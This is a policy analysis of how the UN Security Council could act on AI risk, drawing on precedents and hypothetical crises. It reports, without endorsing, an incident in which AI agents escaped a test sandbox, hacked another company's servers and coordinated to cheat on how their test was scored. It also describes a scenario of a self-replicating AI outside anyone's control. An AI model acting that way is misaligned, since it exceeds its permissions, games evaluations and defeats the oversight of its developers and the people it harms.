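The veto rules out an authorised attack on a project in the United States, China or any other permanent member. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but no veto, and bombing a data centre there could start a nuclear war, which might kill more people than the AI system would. Many other countries have a nuclear-armed ally that would probably protect them in the Council and perhaps with military force.

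That leaves countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful protector. They would generally need foreign chips to build a very large cluster, so suppliers could probably stop such a project earlier and more safely by refusing to sell.

The Council would most plausibly authorise force where the local government wants help. In 2008, with the Somali government's consent, it allowed foreign navies to enter Somalia's waters and use "all necessary means" against pirates. China and Russia both voted for the resolution. The Council could do something similar if a criminal group were running destructive AI agents from a region that the national government did not control.

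## Would the permanent members allow binding action on AI?

Each of the five permanent members can veto a Chapter VII decision on AI. All five set out their views at a ministerial meeting of the Council on 23 September 2026, and none is known to have proposed a binding measure then or since. The United States and Russia want each country to make its own rules. China, France and the United Kingdom want more international rules, but they have not asked the Council to impose them. Given these positions, the five might allow a narrow duty aimed at terrorists, but they are very unlikely to allow a measure against a leading developer.

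### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. At that meeting, China did not want AI to turn into a "runaway horse", and the United States objected to its use for censorship or repression, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an informal session on AI and hate speech that December (Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025)). US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the second formal meeting in December 2024, and South Korea held an open debate in September 2025. At the debate, Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged the Council to "govern the age of AI" as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons and peacekeeping, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’,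 Cautions Secretary-General*.

France called the September 2026 meeting two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Four outsiders briefed the members.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. He rejected their argument that competition forces them to go on. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also called for governments to license the most advanced AI.

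Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and for fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate advanced systems and verify each other's compliance (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that he thought the dangers serious enough to concern the Council as well as ministries of economy and technology.

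Clément Delangue of Hugging Face saw unequal access to AI as the greatest danger. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This is a problem for any Council rule that restricts open models, because the rule could also take defensive tools away from people under attack.

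Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons comes closest to something the Council could order, because it would add little to what resolution 1540 already requires. Licensing would need a much broader mandate. Standards and incident reports would not require Chapter VII powers.

### What the five governments want

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" (dpa-AFX). He was repeating what President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before. Kratsios said talks in the Council and elsewhere must not "drift towards global governance", and advised other governments to pass laws for their own people, as Americans would for theirs (Yeni Şafak, *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*). He thought bodies like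 the Council should help countries share good practice.

This probably rules out an international licensing system or inspections of American data centres. It does not clearly rule out an AI version of resolution 1540, under which each government would still write its own laws. George W. Bush's administration also distrusted international controls. It rejected a draft inspection agreement for biological weapons in 2001, yet proposed resolution 1540 two years later because it wanted other countries to stop smugglers. A text limited to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction could appeal to Washington for the same reason. Washington would find it much harder to accept a clause that made American companies change their commercial models.

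Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead, and urged countries to support open-source AI. In a July position paper, China had proposed a global system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large models and opposed technological monopolies and "exclusive arrangements" (Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026)).

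China might therefore accept common tests more readily than the United States would. But to China, a ban on exporting chips or model weights would resemble the American controls it wants removed. It would probably support such a ban only against a target it also wanted to restrain, as it did with North Korea until 2017. In November, Fu asked governments not to stretch the idea of national security too far or put up technological barriers, and said the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, according to the Egyptian site Elbalad News. This position favours the UN in general, but not necessarily orders from the Council.

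Russia doubts that the Council should deal with AI as a broad theme. In September 2025 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, warned that the AI race could threaten humanity's existence, but said it was too early for the Council to take up the subject. He preferred UN forums open to more states (TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*). According to TASS's Russian service, he also complained that Western countries have too many seats on the Council and might impose a self-interested approach on others. A year later, according to Xinhua's Chinese service, another Russian deputy ambassador told the Council that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus.

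In October 2026, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said that advances in technology threaten international peace only when they fall into the wrong hands, and that he saw no convincing reason for new preventive limits on military AI (the news site Mosregtoday, citing TASS). Russia would therefore probably reject a finding that AI development in general threatens the peace, but a finding about terrorists' use of AI would fit his argument. Russia might still object to strong monitoring, as its veto of the North Korea panel in 2024 suggests.

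France has made the fullest case for involving the Council. In September it argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because the technology gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and asked states to write rules together within the UN.

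The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave their first duty, protecting people, to private companies. He asked for rigorous testing, more openness from developers and, eventually, "a single set of global principles and standards" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But he planned to pursue these aims through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Neither France nor Britain has cast a veto since 1989, so they are unlikely to block a resolution.

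### Small steps since September

On 23 October 2026 Greece and Latvia set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security (the Bulgarian newspaper Standart). Eight other Council members joined them (Elbalad News). The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* found that the permanent members lacked consensus for a formal AI body. An informal group does not need that consensus, but it cannot issue orders or demand information. Greece leaves the Council at the end of December, so Latvia will need another partner to help run the group.

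The group was due to hold its first session in November, when Latvia held the Council's presidency. Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, said at the start of that month that the Council did not intend to create global rules for AI and that this was a task for the General Assembly (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*). Her statement is significant because Latvia is one of the members most interested in the subject. It may also have been tactical, since reassuring Russia and the United States makes it easier to keep AI on the agenda.

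Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired an open debate on conflict and technology on 24 November. Representatives of 85 states, Microsoft and the International Committee of the Red Cross took part (VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026)). Xinhua reported that Guterres asked for common minimum standards for the most advanced systems, shared methods for verifying risks, and independent oversight. He pointed to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both created by the General Assembly, as ways to build this cooperation. Nebenzya answered that the UN Charter and existing international law remained as relevant as ever (TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*). No resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI is known to have followed by early December.

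The United States and China have dealt with each other directly. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, their governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. They then agreed on a narrow arrangement for incidents and a dialogue on AI. These agreements could help the Council later, because the two governments would find it easier to agree on a text if they already shared information about incidents. But the agreements also give them a reason to keep the most sensitive questions away from the Council's other thirteen members.

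### What could pass, and against whom

The table estimates which measures the Council could realistically adopt and states could carry out, given the positions above. "Regional power" means a country that has strong armed forces or a large economy and, usually, a permanent member willing to protect it. These estimates are inferences from the precedents named, none of which concerned an AI project.

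| Measure | Terrorist group | Small state | Regional power | Permanent member or its companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to legislate | **Likely.** Resolution 1540 | **Possible.** In 2007 the Council put an agreement on a tribunal for Lebanon into force without its parliament's approval | **Unlikely.** India and Pakistan ignored a 1998 call to end their nuclear weapons programmes | **Possible if narrow.** Resolution 1540 binds all five |
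| Sanctions | **Likely.** The Islamic State and al-Qaida list | **Possible.** Libya, 1992 | **Unlikely.** Iran, where Russia and China now deny that UN sanctions apply | **Blocked for major developers.** The Council did list small traders based in China in 2018 |
| Inspection | **Possible if the host agrees.** A UN team investigated Islamic State's crimes in Iraq from 2017 | **Possible if its protector agrees.** Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | **Very unlikely.** Iraq accepted inspectors after losing a war | **By consent only.** The START treaty, 1991 |
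| Force | **Possible if the host agrees.** Somali pirates, 2008 | **Very unlikely.** Libya, 2011, which made Russia and China more suspicious | **Very unlikely.** Iraq, 1990, after it invaded Kuwait | **Blocked.** No precedent |

Whether the permanent members would allow binding action depends more on its target than on its severity. The Council has authorised force against pirates, but it could not make a permanent member accept a single inspector, because that member would veto the resolution. The companies building the most advanced AI systems are mostly based in permanent members. A small state that hosts one of their data centres may in practice be protected by the same veto.

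A general duty to legislate is the only measure that has regularly bound the permanent members. They accepted one in 2001 and another in 2004, when they already had most of the necessary laws and expected other countries to do most of the work. An AI duty would also have to seem to require little of them. A rule against helping terrorists use AI to build biological weapons probably would meet that condition, but a duty to stop training systems that their operators cannot control would not, unless American and Chinese officials had first concluded that such systems endangered their own countries.

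The estimates for terrorist groups are the most reliable, but a measure that passes easily may change little, because Resolutions 1373 and 1540 already forbid most of the conduct it would cover. The new element would be a duty on AI companies to check customers and guard their models, and negotiators would be tempted to weaken it.

### Would the powerful exempt themselves?

At the September meeting, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that others had shaped (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*). A year earlier, Sierra Leone's foreign minister had asked the Council for global rules to limit the power of a few countries and companies. Council action could instead add to that power, because the United States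 and China could vote for sanctions on other countries' AI projects and veto the same sanctions on their own.

The usual argument is that rules on AI will fail without the United States and China. The two governments have authority over most of the leading developers and can inspect the largest data centres, and the United States can cut off much of the supply of chips. A rule adopted by every other country would not cover the most capable systems.

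This argument supports including the United States and China, but it is a poor reason to exempt them. If they matter because they control the most capable systems, a rule that exempts those systems misses much of the danger. They also cannot enforce an embargo without help from customs officers and regulators in many other states. Governments that thought the rule unfair could comply slowly or not at all, as African states did when they defied the flight ban on Libya.

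The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that a bargain between unequal states can work but can also cause lasting resentment. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons but promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate towards disarmament. Most other states joined, and many of them have complained ever since that the five broke their promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A similar bargain on AI would need obligations that the leading countries could not postpone, such as making their own developers meet the new standard before developers elsewhere had to.

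Elected members have some power to insist on this, because a draft needs at least four of their votes to pass. On balance, the objection should defeat a text that lets permanent members license their own companies and inspect everyone else's, but it is much weaker against a general duty that applies to American and Chinese developers from the start.

### Ways round a veto

The General Assembly can act when a veto stops the Council. Its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution allows it to meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. Nine Council members can call the session, and their vote cannot be vetoed. The ten members of the new expert group could therefore call one if they all agreed. The Council used this procedure in February 2022, after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. In the Assembly, 141 states then voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia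 kept fighting.

The Assembly could also recommend that states stop supplying a dangerous AI project. In 2021, after a military coup in Myanmar, it called on states to stop arms from reaching the country, but Russia abstained and kept supplying the army. Such a vote could help governments justify export restrictions they already wanted, but it would not make an unwilling government stop.

Since April 2022 the Assembly has also met within ten working days of every veto to debate it. It invites the member that cast the veto to explain it, but the member may decline. The debate adds a little political pressure, mostly on governments that care about their reputation in the Assembly. It has no effect on a hidden veto, because when a sponsor withdraws a draft there is no veto to debate. To trigger a debate, supporters of an AI resolution would therefore have to put it to a vote and have it vetoed.

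Council debates may have some legal value even if they produce no binding action. *Aware but Unwired* argues that when governments keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, they help form customary international law, which develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires. But a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it. Kratsios and Nebenzya have been putting American and Russian objections on record, so the states that matter most could claim this exception.

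States can start a treaty without anyone's permission, but it binds only those that join. None of the nuclear-armed states joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons that 122 countries adopted in 2017, and the United States and China could likewise stay out of an AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024. The United States under President Biden was among the first to sign, but the convention does not cover national defence and lets governments exempt their national security work. Similar exceptions could attract the major powers to another AI treaty, but they would leave some of the most dangerous uses outside it.

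Coalitions of willing states can act faster than the Council. The eleven governments that monitor sanctions on North Korea did not need a Council vote, and a few chip-producing countries could agree to refuse sales to a project they considered dangerous. This would work best against a country that cannot make its own chips and less well against China. A coalition that tried to cut off an American developer would face opposition from Washington, and many of the machines and chips involved depend on American technology.

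Governments with large markets can also regulate foreign companies that sell there. The EU's AI Act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so European regulators can demand safety tests as a condition of sale. This lets the EU regulate companies that the Council cannot, though a developer could still train a system at home and keep it off the European market.

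Without a Council decision, members of a coalition could not rely on Article 103 if their measures broke a trade or investment treaty. They would have to invoke the national security exceptions in those agreements, and arbitrators and trade panels can sometimes review their use.

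## Could a crisis produce rapid agreement?

A disaster could change the positions governments took in 2026. The Council has sometimes created a binding rule within days of a shock, but it has also failed to act during a war or an epidemic it knew about. For the two epidemics in this table, the count starts on the day the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency.

| Shock | Council action | Days elapsed | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Type of measure |
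|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Resolution 660, 2 August | 0 | 14-0-0 (Yemen did not vote) | Demand to withdraw |
| | Resolution 661, 6 August | 4 | 13-0-2 | Sanctions on nearly all trade |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Resolution 1368, 12 September | 1 | 15-0-0 | Condemnation |
| | Resolution 1373, 28 September | 17 | 15-0-0 | Binding duties on all states |
| Madrid bombings, 11 March 2004 | Resolution 1530, 11 March | 0 | 15-0-0 | Condemnation |
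| Ghouta chemical attack, 21 August 2013 | Resolution 2118, 27 September | 37 | 15-0-0 | Binding order to disarm |
| Downing of flight MH17, 17 July 2014 | Resolution 2166, 21 July | 4 | 15-0-0 | Demand for access to the crash site |
| | Draft creating a tribunal, 29 July 2015 | 377 | 11-1-3 | Vetoed by Russia |
| Ebola, 8 August 2014 | Resolution 2177, 18 September | 41 | 15-0-0 | Appeals to states |
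| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | Resolution 2532, 1 July | 153 | 15-0-0 | Demand for ceasefires |
| Russia invades Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Draft demanding withdrawal, 25 February | 1 | 11-1-3 | Vetoed by Russia |

The Council can condemn an attack within a day. Resolutions 661, 1373 and 2118, which imposed the heaviest duties, took between 4 and 37 days. Eight events are too few to prove a rule, and the length of the slower responses depends on the starting date. For example, the Council's response to Ebola took about six months if counted from March 2014, when WHO announced the outbreak.

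### The Ghouta deal

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from about 300 to more than 1,400. UN investigators were already in the city to look into earlier allegations, and on 16 September they confirmed the use of sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker. Western governments blamed the Syrian army, while Russia blamed the rebels.

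President Obama threatened air strikes. Britain's Parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for an approval it seemed unlikely to give. On 9 September a reporter asked US Secretary of State John Kerry whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could do anything to prevent an attack. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but that Assad was not about to do it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea the same day. After three days of talks in Geneva, the two men announced a plan on 14 September to remove or destroy the weapons by the middle of 2014. Syria submitted its papers to join the Chemical Weapons Convention that day.

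On 27 September the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) approved a detailed timetable in The Hague. A few hours later, the Security Council adopted resolution 2118 with that timetable attached. The Council determined that the use of chemical weapons in Syria threatened international peace and decided that Syria must comply, but it did not say who had carried out the attack. Any penalties for noncompliance would need another resolution, which Russia could veto and later did.

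The United States got rid of Syria's large arsenal without going to war, Russia saved an ally from air strikes, and the Syrian government stayed in power.

The UN and the OPCW set up a joint mission of about 100 people under the Dutch diplomat Sigrid Kaag. By the end of October 2013, Syria had disabled the equipment at its declared production sites. It then missed several deadlines for moving the chemicals, but the last of roughly 1,300 declared tonnes left the port of Latakia on 23 June 2014. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous materials at sea, and plants in four countries destroyed most of the rest. In January 2016, the OPCW announced that the whole declared stockpile had been destroyed.

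The destruction covered only the chemical weapons Syria had declared. OPCW specialists kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, and Syria kept amending it. In October 2017 the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed renewing the mechanism's mandate. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 further sites might have been part of the programme.

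The deal was still worth making, since 1,300 tonnes of chemicals would otherwise have stayed in a country at civil war. A similar deal on AI could be reached just as quickly and fail in the same way. A government under threat could declare its largest data centres, let inspectors seal them, and keep a copy of the model somewhere else.

### What allowed the Council to act quickly

Four conditions seem to help the Council agree quickly: no permanent member protects the culprit, members share a fear, a draft text is ready, and the measure places little burden on its drafters.

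The invasion of Kuwait met the first of these only because the Soviet Union, which had been Iraq's main arms supplier, joined the United States in condemning it on the second day. Ukraine is the clearest failure. The sponsors removed a reference to Chapter VII from their draft, hoping that China would abstain. China did, but Russia was certain to oppose a demand for its own withdrawal.

The Council could agree after Ghouta, even though Russia protected Syria, because Russia could accept the measure. Russia's votes after the downing of Flight MH17 also depended on what was proposed. A missile brought down the airliner over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later, Russia voted for a resolution that supported an independent investigation and named no culprit. A year later, when suspicion had fallen on Russia and the forces it backed, Russia vetoed a tribunal that could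 have prosecuted those responsible.

Fear is a much weaker predictor of rapid agreement, because governments that share a fear may still disagree about who caused the danger. Every government feared COVID-19, yet the Council took five months to adopt a resolution on it, largely because the United States and China were quarrelling over WHO. Guterres appealed for a worldwide ceasefire on 23 March 2020, and the Council endorsed the idea 100 days later. In resolution 2532, it demanded a halt to fighting in all the conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. Few of the warring parties stopped fighting.

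Having a text ready saves time. The United States circulated its draft of resolution 1373 on 26 September 2001, and the Council adopted it two days later at a meeting that lasted about five minutes. Much of the resolution's first paragraph came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified. But a ready text cannot help if a permanent member rejects its purpose. France and Tunisia had a COVID-19 draft for months, and the sponsors of both vetoed drafts had finished their wording.

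The Ebola and COVID-19 resolutions required little of Council members, which helped them agree. The Ebola resolution imposed no sanctions, and the COVID-19 ceasefire exempted operations against Islamic State, al-Qaida and other listed terrorist groups, so the countries fighting them could carry on. By contrast, an MH17 tribunal would have seriously harmed Russia's interests. What a government will accept also changes with events. The United States was not among the four states that had ratified the terrorist financing treaty before the attacks of 2001, but seventeen days after them it joined the rest of the Council in making similar rules compulsory for all countries. A government's objections in a quiet year are therefore an imperfect guide to how it would vote after a catastrophe.

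Only the first of the four comes close to being necessary, provided it also covers a permanent member's own interests. The other three mostly affect how long agreement takes and how demanding the text is.

### The wrong culprit in Madrid

On 11 March 2004, three days before Spain's general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government blamed ETA, an armed Basque separatist group. Spain was then an elected member of the Council, and it insisted that the resolution name ETA. The Council adopted resolution 1530 on the day of the bombings, condemning attacks "perpetrated by the terrorist group ETA".

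That day Spanish police also found a van containing detonators and a recording of Koranic verses. Within days investigators had turned their attention to jihadists. In 2007 a Spanish court convicted members of a jihadist cell and found no evidence that ETA had taken part. The Council is not known to have corrected the resolution.

The mistake of blaming ETA did limited damage because the Council imposed no sanctions on the group. It would have been much worse if states had frozen assets or attacked a country because of it. The Council could have condemned the attack without naming a culprit. A day after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it condemned them and declared them a threat to the peace without naming al-Qaida. Its first texts on Ghouta and MH17 also left investigators to identify who was responsible.

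This practice would suit AI particularly well because an attacker can rent servers in a third country or use a stolen model, and a company may not know at first that its own system is involved.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to isolate them while the company was testing their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that AI agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

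Stanciuc lists five other incidents: an earlier one in May involving OpenAI's agents, and four in which Anthropic's models reached real outside systems during similar tests.

OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes an inquiry by three people who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. One investigator, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be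 the last one we get".

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the inquiry to events between 7 and 13 July. The agents misused OpenAI's systems from May until 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. They took no payment, and their account is the best independent one, but it does not establish whether the company could have prevented the attack, which the Council would need to know.

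The Council met on 23 September, 69 days after Hugging Face's announcement. A few days earlier, the UN's scientific panel had concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control such systems, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The Council members' new expert group on technology first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues. The Council is not known to have issued any text on the incident.

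The four conditions explain this quite well. OpenAI is an American company, and the United States could have vetoed any measure against it. Hugging Face is also based in the United States, so no foreign government had an obvious grievance. Fear was limited because nobody died and the attackers took little. Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", but Delangue, whose company was the victim, thought some coverage of AI needlessly alarmed the public by describing the systems in human terms.

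No one had a text ready either. Xinhua reported that Bengio asked governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which is roughly the minimum a reporting rule would need. Later attempts to write AI rules elsewhere in the UN did not go well. Global Issues noted that about 100 countries failed in November to open negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes a General Assembly committee approving a draft on the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected to the draft.

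Washington was apparently unwilling to make even a small commitment. In September and October, France asked the other G7 governments to form a group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States would not join the other six in a statement and wanted to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). An unnamed White House official called the proposal vague and worried about bureaucracy. France then turned to the companies, and on 9 November seven of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a text on independent assessments, incident reports and ways to interrupt a model. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

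Still, the Council rarely reacts to a break-in at a single company, whoever is responsible, so its silence in 2026 is weak evidence of how it would respond to thousands of deaths. It can also be slow even when nobody objects to the aim. In October it unanimously adopted a Greek draft on digital technology and the abuse of children in armed conflict. The text mostly makes recommendations, but members had negotiated for several months over its scope, its cost and cooperation with technology companies, according to Elbalad News.

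### Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen

The next four crises are hypothetical, and the forecasts are inferences from the cases above. In the first, people in several cities fall ill with an engineered virus. Police raid a flat, find a laboratory and recover conversations in which an AI system helped a terrorist group design the virus.

The Council would act fastest in this case, because no permanent member would defend the group and all five would fear the next attack. It could issue a condemnation within a day or two of the discovery. Within a month it could probably order every state to criminalise this use of AI, require checks on customers who want sensitive biological help, and make developers protect the relevant models from theft. It could take much of the wording from Resolution 1540 and Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons.

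Agreement could be delayed if doctors took weeks to realise that the outbreak was deliberate, because the Council's talks would effectively start only then. Governments might also argue about the AI model. If a Chinese company had published it for anyone to download, American diplomats would want that mentioned in the text, and the talks could start to resemble those on COVID-19. Naming the group could also cause delay. According to Global Issues, references to specific groups were one reason for the tense talks over the Council's counter-terrorism statement in September 2026.

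The Council probably could not agree within a month to ban the publication of powerful models or to require a licence for all training, because both rules would reach far beyond the attack. If it tried, the drafters should at least include an end date, since states are still bound by Resolution 1373, which the Council wrote in seventeen days in 2001.

### A system spreads and nobody controls it

Suppose an AI system copies itself onto servers in forty countries and starts to disrupt payments and hospital records. Its developer has lost control of it, and nobody has claimed it as a weapon.

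The lack of an enemy would make agreement easier, as it did with Ebola. The permanent members would all be victims, and both leading AI powers have accepted the principle that humans should control AI. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Xi said in Washington in September that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Within a month, the Council could probably determine that there was a threat to the peace, call on states to share technical data and isolate affected machines, and support a UN emergency mission. The General Assembly backed such a mission for Ebola the day after the Council adopted its resolution on the outbreak.

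A binding order to disconnect machines on an agreed list might also pass if the damage was severe. An order to shut down whole data centres would be much harder to pass, since hospitals and banks use them too. The Council would be even less likely to make the developer hand over its model to foreign investigators, though they might need it to understand the system.

A month is also a long time in such a crisis. In July, OpenAI's agents went from their first foothold on Hugging Face's servers to extensive control of several groups of machines in about a day. Network operators and national cyber agencies would have to do the urgent work before diplomats had finished a draft. The Council could help most by dealing with countries that refused to cooperate and by setting rules for the next case.

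### A state attacks with AI

In the third crisis, a country's electricity grid fails in midwinter and people die in the cold. The country's intelligence service says a neighbour's armed forces used AI agents to cause the failure, but the neighbour denies it.

If the accused state had no powerful friends and the evidence was public, the Council could impose sanctions within weeks, as it did on Iraq in 1990. Iraq's occupation of Kuwait was plain to see, but the evidence in an AI crisis might consist of intercepted messages that the victim did not want to reveal and computer records that only specialists could judge. Investigators might also need developers' records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said that a full investigation of an AI incident, including how a model was trained to behave as it did, could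 take weeks or months. METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts sooner.

In the first month, the Council's best resolution would resemble the one it adopted four days after MH17 was shot down. It could condemn the attack, demand that all such attacks stop, and set up an investigation with a deadline, without naming a culprit. Russia and China might accept this even if a friendly government were suspected, because it would commit them to nothing further. The victim would dislike it, and might strike back under Article 51 before the investigators reported.

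If the attacker were a permanent member, the Council could adopt almost nothing of substance. It would hold an emergency meeting and vote on a draft resolution, which the attacker would veto, as Russia did the day after it invaded Ukraine. A permanent member would usually protect a close ally in the same way once investigators had named the ally as the attacker.

### A permanent member's own company causes a disaster

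Suppose an American developer's AI agents, acting without orders from anyone, disable emergency services in three European countries, killing hundreds of people. The same problem would arise if the developer were Chinese.

The other members could call a meeting, because no one can veto the agenda. All members, including the United States, could probably agree within a month on a statement of sympathy and a request for technical help. They might also agree on a resolution encouraging governments to report AI incidents, if it did not mention the company. Sanctions, compulsory inspections or an order to stop training would fail. A tribunal would be vetoed, as Russia vetoed the proposed MH17 tribunal. Victims might do better in national courts. In 2022, more than seven years after Russia's veto, a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence over MH17.

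A bargain like the one over Ghouta is possible but would be harder to reach. The American threat of air strikes gave Syria and Russia a reason to make concessions, but nobody could credibly threaten the United States or China in that way. Europe could put real pressure on the company by threatening to close its market to it, though it would be acting outside the Council.

Agreement would be more likely if the disaster also killed people in the company's own country. Public anger might force the government to regulate its developers, which would give it a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. The Council could extend those rules to other countries quickly, as it did with counterterrorism rules after September 2001. They would reflect what the permanent member was already willing to do at home, and it would probably have written the first draft.
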